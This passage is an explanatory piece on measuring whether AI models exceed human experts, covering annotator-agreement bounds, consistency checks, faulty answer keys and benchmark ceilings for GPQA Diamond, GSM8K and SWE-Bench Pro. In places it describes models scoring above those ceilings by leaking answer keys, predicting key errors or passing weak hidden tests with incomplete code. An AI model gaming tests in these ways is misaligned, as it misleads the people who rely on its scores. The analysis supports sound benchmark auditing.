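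The best remedy is a result that doesn't depend on human judgement. Chess programs can play each other, and doctors can follow patients until the disease becomes apparent. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line, as it did for the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. People had tried to solve that problem for well over a century, so the proof is good evidence of ability beyond the best mathematicians on at least one problem.

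### Certifying a model without the true answers

For many tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, there is no better answer key than human labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, these labels can still be used to establish that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. The method calculates an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy, then checks whether the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound.

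The maximum comes from how often annotators agree. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is the product of their accuracies, and if they tend to succeed on the same items it is higher. Averaged over all pairs, this gives

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement).

If pairs of annotators agree on 81% of items, the average annotator can be right on at most 90%. The strict formula also pairs each annotator with themselves, at 100% agreement, which makes the maximum looser when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues mostly use a tighter version without these pairs. This version is an approximation, and its maximum can be slightly too low if annotators differ in ability.

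The method uses the model's rate of agreement with the annotators' majority vote as a minimum for its true accuracy. It assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as to repeat the mistake. When the majority is right, agreeing with it means being right, so the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement rate. If a benchmark's answer key is a majority vote, ordinary accuracy is already a minimum of this kind.

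With N items, both figures contain sampling error. Xu and colleagues call the observed maximum U and the observed minimum L, and allow a margin of error for each, t_u and t_l, chosen so that L − t_l = √(U² + t_u). The confidence that the model really is better than the average annotator is then at least

1 − exp(−2N t_u²) − exp(−2N t_l²).

They applied this to film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SST has three labels per item and SNLI five. The confidence scores use the approximate maximum.

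| Test | Annotators' maximum, approximate | Annotators' maximum, strict | Highest model minimum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | None |
| SST, two classes | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 0.62 |
| SNLI | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 0.9999 |

The SNLI result looks almost certain, partly because the test has 10,000 items. But with the strict maximum, the same formula gives a confidence of only about 0.7 for SNLI and none for two-class SST. The five-class result doesn't show that the model was worse than people, since 59.1% is only a minimum.

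### Testing the assumptions

Either part of the method can fail, depending on how errors are related. The maximum it gives for annotators' accuracy is too low if they succeed on different items. Suppose two annotators specialize in different halves of a yes-or-no test, and each gets everything right in their own half and 60% right in the other. They agree on 60% of the questions, so the approximate formula puts their average accuracy at no more than 77%, when it is 80%.

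The model's minimum is more worrying, because models often learn from human labels and may learn human mistakes. Suppose 20% of yes-or-no items are misleading, and each of five annotators gets these wrong 70% of the time. On the other items, annotators are right 98% of the time and the model 99%, but the model has learned to get every misleading item wrong. Pairs of annotators agree on 88.5% of items, which gives an approximate maximum of 94.1% for their average accuracy (95.3% by the strict formula). The model agrees with the majority on 95.9% of items, so by this method it counts as better than the average annotator. But the annotators' average accuracy is actually 84.4%, and the model's is 79.2%.

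Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten crowdworkers labelled 100 computer-generated images with the most common colour among the objects, and another 100 with the most common shape. On the shape task, the chance that a crowdworker was right rose from 54.2% to 58.6% when another crowdworker was right, as the first assumption requires. Where the majority was wrong, the weaker of two models gave the true shape 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. But both models learned from generated images, so presumably they had no human mistakes to copy, which makes the check less reassuring for sentiment models trained on people's labels.

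Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels for any new task. The most useful labels are probably for items where the majority is likely to be wrong, such as items with a narrow vote, and for a random sample of items, to catch errors that everyone shares. If the model repeats the majority's mistakes more often than it corrects them, the certificate is worthless.

Even a valid certificate gives no information about the top human level. Five annotators with an average accuracy of 88% could include one who is always right and four who are right 85% of the time. A model can also beat every annotator just by predicting the majority view.

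### The 2023 critique of language benchmarks

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) criticised claims that language models had surpassed people. At the time, the best systems scored 8.3 points higher than people on SQuAD1.1 and 4.1 points higher on SQuAD2.0, both reading-comprehension tests. But on most SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only part of the test given to the systems, as little as 3% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

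The testers had also scored people by different rules. On one SuperGLUE task, they averaged individual scores instead of taking a vote. For SQuAD1.1, they compared one worker's answer with those of others, which probably understated human ability. One task paid $3.60 an hour. Some answer keys were plainly wrong. One marked "Mass of the object" as a true answer and "The object's mass" as a false one.

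Another objection was that systems could answer correctly for the wrong reasons. Some did surprisingly well at judging whether a sentence followed from another that they had not been shown, because crowdworkers often used words such as "not" when writing contradictions. The accuracy of BERT, a leading model at the time, fell to chance or below on tests designed to remove such cues.

The conclusion that no real evidence supported superhuman claims is now out of date, as the recent proofs in mathematics show. The call for systems to explain their answers is also much less relevant, since current models can write out their reasoning at length, although this explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The objections to the tests hold up better. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge,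 and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. If answer keys are wrong that often, the errors could easily account for a lead of a few points.

Human samples are often still small, but this matters less when the gap is large. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people took the test and all scored at least 94.1%, averaging 96.1%, while the best of six models scored 10.6%. Three participants are enough to show that people were far ahead, but they would not be enough to show that a model scoring 97% had passed the best person.

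### Humanity's First Exam

A model can beat an expert on average and still fail at tasks that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests for such failures with 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three close variants. The tasks include counting mugs in a picture, following simple rules for editing text and noticing that a question rests on a false premise.

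The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Likewise, they kept a variant only if at least one model from a slightly larger panel failed it. Four people then tried each original, and the researchers dropped its whole family of prompts if fewer than three succeeded. In later checks, they removed many more families with ambiguous prompts or wrong answers.

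Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues reported the usual single-try accuracy and the probability that a model would get all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row. If a model gets prompt j right c_j times out of six, its family score is the product of C(c_j,4)/C(6,4) over the four prompts. This measure is strict, since a model with 23 correct answers out of 24 scores only C(5,4)/C(6,4) = 5/15, or 33%.

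| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when the test required consistency. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time. It actually does so much more often because it mostly fails the same few prompts every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

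Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its consistency score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. A model that got the familiar version right for the wrong reasons would make the same mistakes.

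These results don't show that people are more reliable. A single person got 90.8% of the final original prompts right, without a calculator, and nobody measured people's consistency across the variants. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. This is a rough illustration, since human errors are unlikely to be independent. The selection of prompts also distorts the comparison, because the researchers chose prompts that models had failed and most people had passed.

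### Average or worst-case performance

The top human level is an expected score, so a claim that a model exceeds it should rest on the model's average performance. Even human champions make silly mistakes, so a model should not be required to make none. People are also inconsistent. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a question about values around 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but if models are tested for consistency, people should be too.

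A model's average score can be a poor guide to where to use it. Other doctors may catch an error caused by one doctor's blind spot, but a model's blind spot affects everyone who uses it. Switching to another model may not help, because it may have the same blind spot. In one family of four spatial-reasoning prompts in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, although they rarely failed the other three. Opponents can also search for a model's weaknesses, which is how weak players have beaten superhuman Go programs.

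A developer could therefore report both the paired difference in average accuracy and the rate of serious or repeated failures, measuring people in the same way. A model that does better than people on the first measure but worse on the second is superhuman on average. Whether it should replace an expert depends on the consequences of a failure and whether anyone would notice it in time.

### Consistency checks where nobody knows the answer

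Counting failures normally requires knowing the right answers, which may be impossible once a model is better than every available judge. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead look for sets of answers that can't all be right. The tester needs a rule for how the true answers must be related when the inputs are related in a certain way. For example, a team's chance of surviving the group stage of a tournament can't be lower than its chance of winning the tournament.

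Fluri and colleagues tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but lowered this to zero after Black played the move it had recommended.

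Increasing search computation eightfold reduced the number of these errors by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them. An evolutionary search for positions that cause large disagreements found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so random checks may miss most of the serious errors in a strong model.

The same study tested language models that are now obsolete, but its checks can still be applied to new ones. In 10.9% of pairs, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. When the researchers told it to consider both questions together, that figure fell to 2.9%, but the rate of large disagreements between its answers to paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a model to pass one check may therefore not make it more consistent in general. In a legal test, for 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5-turbo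 denied bail but approved it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

Failed checks can also put a ceiling on a model's accuracy without an answer key. If a model is tested on pairs of questions that must have the same answer, and it gives different answers in 10% of the pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. At least 5% of all its answers are therefore wrong, so its accuracy is at most 95%. The model can't be better than an expert whose true accuracy on the same questions is 96%.

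Consistency checks can refute a claim that a model exceeds the top human, but passing them does little to support one. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly consistent across opposites and paraphrases, and satisfies Bayes' rule, without knowing anything about the future. Supporting the claim still requires outcomes, competition or verifiable answers.

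## Finding the highest score a multiple-choice answer key allows

When an answer key contains mistakes, even someone with perfect knowledge loses marks. Suppose a share e of a test's questions are faulty, and a perfect solver matches the key on a share g of those. The solver earns 1 − e from the sound questions and another e·g from the faulty ones, so

answer-key ceiling = 1 − e + e·g = 1 − e(1 − g).

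If 5% of questions are faulty, the ceiling is 95% when g = 0, 96.25% when g = 1/4, and 100% when g = 1.

### How different faults affect the ceiling

To estimate g, an auditor has to know what is wrong with each faulty question. These are the usual faults on a test with four options.

| Fault | What a perfect solver does | g |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key: one option is right, but the key names another | Picks the right option and loses the mark | 0 |
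| Several right answers, of which the key accepts one | Picks any of them | 1/2 if two are right, 1/3 if three are |
| Missing information | Rules out some options and guesses among the rest | 1/4 or higher |
| Unanswerable: no option is right, or the question contradicts itself | Guesses | 1/4 |
| A slip that leaves the intended answer clear | Answers the question the writer meant to ask | Close to 1 |

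Well-known benchmarks contain many faulty questions and answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes an arithmetic question that mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but has 2 as its answer. Another question begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. A question from MMLU, the academic exam, asks about a curve without giving its equations. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports MMLU questions that lost their correct answer when someone cut the options from five to four.

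Most tests have a mixture of faults, and the losses add up. If a 200-question test has four wrong keys, four questions with two right answers and four unanswerable questions, a perfect solver loses 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 marks on average, so the ceiling is 95.5%.

An unanswerable question can be corrected instead of deleted. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) looks at questions that ask for a medical risk score when the patient's notes lack the necessary data. It suggests keeping these questions, changing the answer to "N/A" and telling the model that declining to answer is sometimes correct. The questions then have a right answer and test something useful.

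The ceiling applies to a solver who answers from knowledge of the subject. A model can score above it by luck, by predicting question writers' mistakes, or by having had access to the answer key. A model trained on the key could score 100% even if half the key's answers were wrong.

### GPQA Diamond and its expert scores

GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that a search engine is little help. GPQA Diamond, which most developers report, has 198 questions with four options each. According to a post by one of GPQA's creators on an NYU site, experts wrote the questions, two other experts in the field answered each one, and three skilled people from other fields also tried it. The writers revised their questions once, after the first expert answered. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the whole project cost about $120,000.

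A question qualified for Diamond if both experts' answers matched the key, or if one did and the other expert made a clear, demonstrable mistake. According to Vals AI's leaderboard page, *GPQA Diamond*, at most one of the three non-experts could have answered correctly.

Published reports give at least four different scores for human experts on GPQA, and they measure different things.

| Expert score | Questions | What it measures |
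|---|---|---|
| 65% | All those collected, before any selection | How often the validating experts matched the key |
| 74% | All those collected | The same, but counting experts' admitted mistakes as agreement |
| 81.2% | Diamond | How often the validating experts matched the key on the questions that passed |
| 69.7% | Diamond | How often new experts matched the key |

GPQA reports that a review of every response found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described having made a mistake. A quarter of 35% is about 9%, so counting these cases as agreements raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%.

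The third figure is too high to serve as a human baseline, because the validators' answers helped decide which questions were included. At least one of the two validators was right on every Diamond question, so their average could not have fallen below 50% even if they had all been guessing. OpenAI got the 69.7% figure by having PhD-level experts take the test for the 2024 launch of its o1 model. Those experts' answers played no part in choosing the questions, so their score is the fairer estimate of how specialists perform. The 65% figure comes from the full collection but is often cited incorrectly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another leaderboard page, gives it as the expert score on the 198 Diamond questions.

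None of these figures is the answer-key ceiling of GPQA Diamond, because an expert who misses a sound question lowers the expert score but not the ceiling. The NYU post suggests using 74% as the ceiling for the full collection, and estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound, probably near the top of that range.

### Estimating the number of faulty questions

A rough calculation shows how many faulty questions could have slipped past two experts. Suppose 26% of the collected questions were faulty, which is a pessimistic estimate, and an expert matched a faulty key a quarter of the time. To score 65% overall, the experts must have been right on 79% of the sound questions, since 0.74 × 0.79 + 0.26 × 0.25 = 0.65. Two experts would then both match the key on 62% of sound questions, or 46% of the collection, and on 1/16 of faulty ones, or 1.6% of the collection. Faulty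 questions would make up 1.6 / 47.8 = 3.4% of those that passed, or about 7 in 198.

This estimate leaves out the questions that got in despite one expert's mistake, and it assumes that experts match faulty keys only by chance. If the writer and both validators share a misconception, the question passes every time, so the real number could be higher.

A later recheck came to the same number. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, check all 198 questions, and marked seven (3.5%) as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question's author. For several of these, one of the original validators had also doubted the answer. But the specialists saw a worked solution arguing for the official answer, which makes mistakes easier to miss than if they had solved the question first. Seven is therefore more likely to be too low than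 too high.

The next table gives the ceiling for seven faulty questions and for two larger numbers.

| Faulty questions out of 198 | g = 0 | g = 1/4 | g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96.5% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| 16 | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.0% |

With 16 faulty questions and g = 1/4, a perfect solver gets 182 + 4 = 186 questions right on average, or 93.9%. Luck on the faulty questions gives this ceiling a standard deviation of √(16 × 1/4 × 3/4) = 1.7 questions, or 0.9 percentage points.

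### Why the best models score about 96%

In Artificial Analysis' tests on GPQA, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and 96.1% at two reasoning settings, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%. On the Vals AI leaderboard, the best score on 1 September 2026 was 95.45%, and 17 models scored between 92% and 95.45%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May.

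If the ceiling were 94%, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the top score of 96.3%. A model that got all 182 sound questions right would still need to match nearly nine of the 16 faulty keys to reach that score. A model that guessed on those 16 would match nine or more only 0.7% of the time. Testing hundreds of models makes one such result more likely, but several have scored above 95%.

The usual margin of error for GPQA Diamond doesn't explain the gap between 96% and 94%. Epoch AI gives standard errors of 2 to 3 points for its own runs, but most of that error reflects which questions happen to be on the test, which matters for claims about science questions in general. The ceiling and the model's score both concern the same 198 questions, so the only relevant error is the randomness in the model's answers, which repeated runs can reduce. Epoch AI also compared eight developers' own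 scores with its independent runs and found no significant differences, so inflated reporting is an unlikely explanation.

Scoring rules can affect scores as much as the faults do. *The Metanym Game* (2026) rescored twelve models on GPQA Diamond, giving credit only for answers stated explicitly at the end. Three models lost 1.5 to 3.5 points. Anyone who compares a score with a ceiling should first check how the software extracted the answers.

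The simplest explanation is that fewer than 16 questions are faulty. With seven faulty questions, the ceiling is 96.5% to 97.3%, just above the best scores. Conversely, if a model scores 96.3% without having seen the key or guessed its mistakes, at most about seven questions can have wrong keys, assuming a solver would match the key on none of them (g = 0). The limit rises to about ten if a solver would match the key on a quarter of them.

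**Agreement with the key's mistakes.** If there are 16 faulty questions, a model that answers every sound question correctly must match the key on 54% of the faulty ones (g = 0.54) to score 96.3%. This is fairly plausible because many mistakes are predictable. For example, a physics question discussed in the NYU post wrongly refers to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state (only processes acting on states have them) and gives an incorrect coefficient. One validator agreed with the key anyway, and a physicist later confirmed that the intended answer was still identifiable. According to the post, once scores pass the ceiling, further gains increasingly come from predicting question writers' mistakes.

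GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, provides some evidence that models do this. Vendrow and colleagues found 27 faulty questions in a sample of 300, or 9%, yet the leading models of the time scored around 95% on the benchmark. Even if they got every sound question right, they must have matched the key on roughly 44% of the faulty ones. GSM8K answers are numbers the model has to supply, so blind guesses would almost never match the key.

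**Leaked answers.** GPQA's questions and answers have been public since 2023, and a model may have seen them in training. Wrong keys are useful for detecting this, because a model that reasons well should reject them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) flagged keys in tests where a model picks the better of several responses. Skywork-Reward V2, a small model built to rate other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel don't treat this as proof of a leak, since tuning a model to a particular benchmark can produce the same pattern. They found no such excess agreement on the factual multiple-choice tests they studied.

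Answers to individual questions can distinguish between these explanations, which the overall score can't do. A model that has never seen the key should almost never match an unpredictable mistake in it, such as a mistyped letter. Matching a predictable mistake is no evidence of a leak. Testers can also correct the wording or replace the options and check whether the model's answer changes as it should, or compare its score with its score on newly written questions of the same difficulty.

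On present evidence, a small number of faults best explains the scores on GPQA Diamond. The two estimates of about seven faults are rough, but they fit the scores without assuming leaks, and a ceiling between 96% and 98% seems likely. Differences among the top models then amount to a few questions, some of which have disputed answers.

### Hand-checking the misses and some of the hits

An auditor with limited time should start with the questions that strong models get wrong. Vendrow and colleagues did this for samples from fifteen benchmarks that models had nearly mastered. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They then corrected errors in the answer key and removed flawed questions. They call the revised sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

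The samples from the fourteen text benchmarks contained 3,062 questions. Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 bad questions (10%), about twelve times as many as the 26 (0.8%) whose answer keys they corrected. They removed none from two of the logic tests, but between 41 and 86 of the 250 questions from each of three reading tests, often because nobody could list every acceptable answer. On the fifteenth benchmark, which asks about photographs, they removed 352 of 600 questions.

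Cleaning the benchmarks also exposed real failures that people had dismissed as noise. Faulty questions caused more than half of the models' errors on most of the benchmarks, but on most of them no model got a perfect score even after the cleaning. For example, when told that someone had stirred coffee with a pen and that "it got full of ink", several models from early 2025 answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. A score that has levelled off near 95% can therefore reflect a faulty key, real mistakes by the model, or both.

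A quicker method is to check only the questions that almost every model misses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) took 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and checked those that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other questions with very low scores were difficult or depended on an image or an earlier question.

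Checking only the questions that models miss gives a minimum for the number of faulty questions, because models' answers sometimes match a faulty key. Truong and colleagues later found 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K that the platinum check had missed. Reviewers can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the hits. Suppose models miss 60 questions on a 1,000-question test, and reviewers find that 30 of those are faulty. If they then check 150 of the other 940 at random and find three more faulty questions, or 2%, that suggests about 19 among all the hits and 49 in the whole test. The estimate of e is then about 4.9%, rather than the 3% found by checking only the misses. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for e is wide, from about 3.4% to 8.4%.

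Faulty questions matter even when the models' answers match the key. A perfect solver may lose marks on them, so the answer-key ceiling can be lower than the models' actual score.

### Flagging questions from patterns of answers

Reviewers can't read every question on a large test, but they can use statistics to choose which ones to check. On a sound question, stronger models should do better than weaker ones. If weaker models choose the keyed answer more often than stronger ones do, the question or its key is probably flawed.

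Truong and colleagues base this on an assumption that most benchmarks already make, which is that a model's average score captures its ability. It implies that a model with ability θ answers question j correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − zⱼ)),

where zⱼ is the question's difficulty and e is here the base of natural logarithms. Under this formula, models that get one question right are more likely to get any other right as well. A question whose results correlate negatively with the rest breaks the pattern, so the method puts it near the top of a list for experts to review.

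Truong and colleagues tried this on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models for each. They had people with relevant knowledge check the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had a real flaw. Some flaws would be hard to find by reading the questions. In a Thai exam, scanning software had misread a seven as a three, because the two numerals look alike in Thai. On GSM8K, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had problems, 93% of which were in the scoring software.

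The method needs a varied group of models, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, with new ones added every quarter. A question without errors can also have a negative correlation if it tests a different skill from the rest.

### Response curves with an upper limit

Land and Bikel fit a more flexible curve to each question. It comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams. The probability that a model with ability θ matches the key is

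P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the key with probability c, often by guessing, and an arbitrarily strong model matches it with probability d. The table shows the curve's values for a four-option question with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

| Ability of the model | Sound question (d = 1) | Unanswerable question (d = 0.25) | Wrong key (d = 0) |
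|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 25% | 13% |
| 1 (strong) | 91% | 25% | 3% |
| 2 (very strong) | 99% | 25% | Under 1% |

In principle, averaging d over all the questions gives the answer-key ceiling, because d is the expected mark of an arbitrarily strong solver on each one. In practice, the fitted values are too unstable for that. One question with a wrong key came out at d = 0.73, although stronger models were less likely to agree with the key. Land and Bikel therefore fit each curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and calculate

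Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ measures how well the curve explains the answers (the average log-likelihood per model). If Δℓ is positive, the answers look more like those to a question with a wrong key. An unanswerable question should give a value near zero, because a flat line fits about equally well either way, so this test may not catch it.

The study used 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. It dropped questions with tied votes or the same answer from every model, then flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164 as suspicious. Of the 200 most suspicious, excluding those with more than one defensible answer, 95% had wrong keys. Among all 874, 81% had wrong or debatable keys, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading other models' arguments for each side, and people reviewed only some of the judgements.

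A much simpler method, ranking the questions by how many of the ten best models chose a different answer from the key, did almost as well. Of the top 200 questions in that ranking, 91.5% had wrong keys. An auditor without a statistician could reasonably start with this method. The curves also need many models. With 29 models, 90% of the top 100 questions had wrong keys, but with seven models only 71% did.

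On GPQA Diamond, the curves flagged 6 of the 165 questions that Land and Bikel included. This is 3.6%, close to the 3.5% that Recchia and colleagues found by hand, but it isn't clear whether the two lists contain the same questions. Land and Bikel assume that all six are sound, but they didn't have experts check them. They think GPQA's wrong options are so tempting that weak models guess at random while better models agree on a plausible mistake. That may be true of some, such as a calculation of the number of silicon atoms in two stars. But informed people could well disagree about two of the others, one on the best preparation before a drug-discovery simulation and one on which pitfalls in genomics are "most common".

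The method also misses faulty questions when strong models agree with the key. It flagged 5 of about 1,300 questions (0.4%) in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, while the platinum check found faults in 9% of a sample from the original. Part of the difference may come from the format, because the answer options can clarify what an ambiguous question means.

### How common faults are

Gema and co-authors had people re-annotate questions from MMLU to produce a corrected version, MMLU-Redux. They found errors in 6.49% of the questions, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). If that rate holds for the whole exam, the ceiling is 93.5% with g = 0 and 95.1% with g = 1/4. In Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had bad reference answers, so a perfect solver who never matched those answers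 would score 84% on the 99 questions.

Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI agent that checks a task's instructions, reference answer and scoring code for problems. They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major problem, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks and only minor problems in another 15.1%.

| Field | Tasks with a major problem |
|---|---|
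| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |

The agent makes mistakes of its own. When people reviewed 56 of the major problems, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. It also overlooks things: of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 (a test of command-line work) had fixed independently, a version of the agent found 14, or 67%. An auditor can correct for both kinds of error with

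true share ≈ flagged share × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of flagged problems that are real and recall is the share of real problems that the agent flags. Here that gives 25.7% × 0.73 / 0.67 = 28%. The estimate is very rough, because the three numbers come from different sets of tasks, but it suggests that the two errors largely cancel out.

Calculating a ceiling from these rates also requires an estimate of g for each type of problem. For example, a vague scoring guide counts as a major problem in a safety test, but a perfect solver might still get most of the marks. Of the problems found in mathematics and science, about two-thirds were in the instructions, which were often ambiguous, and over a quarter were in the scoring, including wrong reference answers.

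### The same arithmetic in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro shows how the formula works when there are no options to guess from. A model changes the code of a real software project, and hidden tests check whether the change is acceptable. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

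OpenAI's automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks.

If 30% of tasks are broken and a perfect programmer fails all of them, the ceiling is 70%, and a score of 80.3% would be impossible. To reach that score, a model that solves every sound task must also pass 34% of the broken ones, since 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.80. This can happen partly because the hidden tests for some broken tasks check too little. An incomplete solution passes them, and so does a perfect one, so g = 1 for these tasks. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers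 in 9.4%.

If we leave those tasks out, the share that a perfect programmer could fail is 23.3% by the agents' count and 24.7% by the engineers'. The ceiling with g = 0 then rises to 76.7% or 75.3%, respectively. The best model still scores 4 to 5 points above that ceiling, so it must have passed at least 15% to 20% of the tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions.

Some of these tasks would be very hard to pass honestly. In one, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. A model could pass such a task by knowing the project's conventions or by having seen the original code in training. OpenAI found signs of such leaks in an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as its replacement. It has now withdrawn that recommendation.

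### Cleaning a test with the models it will grade

Most of these audits use AI models to find faults in the tests. This is efficient, but it can favour the models that do the checking. Suppose models A and B each get 190 of 200 questions right and miss different ones. Auditors review only A's ten misses. All ten keys are correct, but the auditors find A's reasoning persuasive and wrongly delete two of the questions. A now scores 190 out of 198, or 96.0%, and B scores 188 out of 198, or 94.9%. The audit has given A a one-point lead over an equally good model. If the auditors had changed the two keys to A's answers instead, the lead would be two points.

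Cleaning a benchmark can change rankings a lot, even when it is done well. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last among the models compared on the original GSM8K, but second after faulty questions were removed. Readers need some assurance that such a change reflects better questions and not the biases of the models used to choose them.

Excluding the models being tested from the group that checks the answer key helps, but only partly. When Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from their group of 114 models, the ranking of suspicious questions hardly changed (a correlation of 0.999). But GPT-5.4 still judged which keys were wrong, and the other models may share its misconceptions. If all strong models have learned the same error from the internet, they will reject a correct key, and the statistics will look the same as for a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore treat a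 flag as a reason for someone to review the question, not as grounds for changing the answer.

Human reviewers are the main protection against this, as long as the models don't influence them. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers formed a view from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis. Recchia and colleagues found some evidence that context affects expert judgement. They asked clinicians to answer medical exam questions and evaluate GPT-4's answers, and partway through told them that the model had got only 20% of the set right. One clinician's agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%, although a second group showed no significant change. Reviewers should therefore see the competing answers without knowing which is from the key and which is from a model.

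Expert disagreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians gave the official answer. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions were too hard, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they set those questions aside without declaring them faulty. For such disputed questions, a test's maintainers can ask a third expert who hasn't seen the earlier answers, or look for evidence from outside the audit. Wang and colleagues used outside evidence when they compared their agent's findings with repairs that maintainers had made without seeing those findings.

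Maintainers should set the rules for removing questions before they see how removals affect each model's score, and should also apply them to a random sample of unflagged questions. They should publish the reason for every change and report scores on both the original and cleaned versions. If a model leads on only one version, readers can examine the questions responsible.

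## Estimating the best possible score when answers are uncertain

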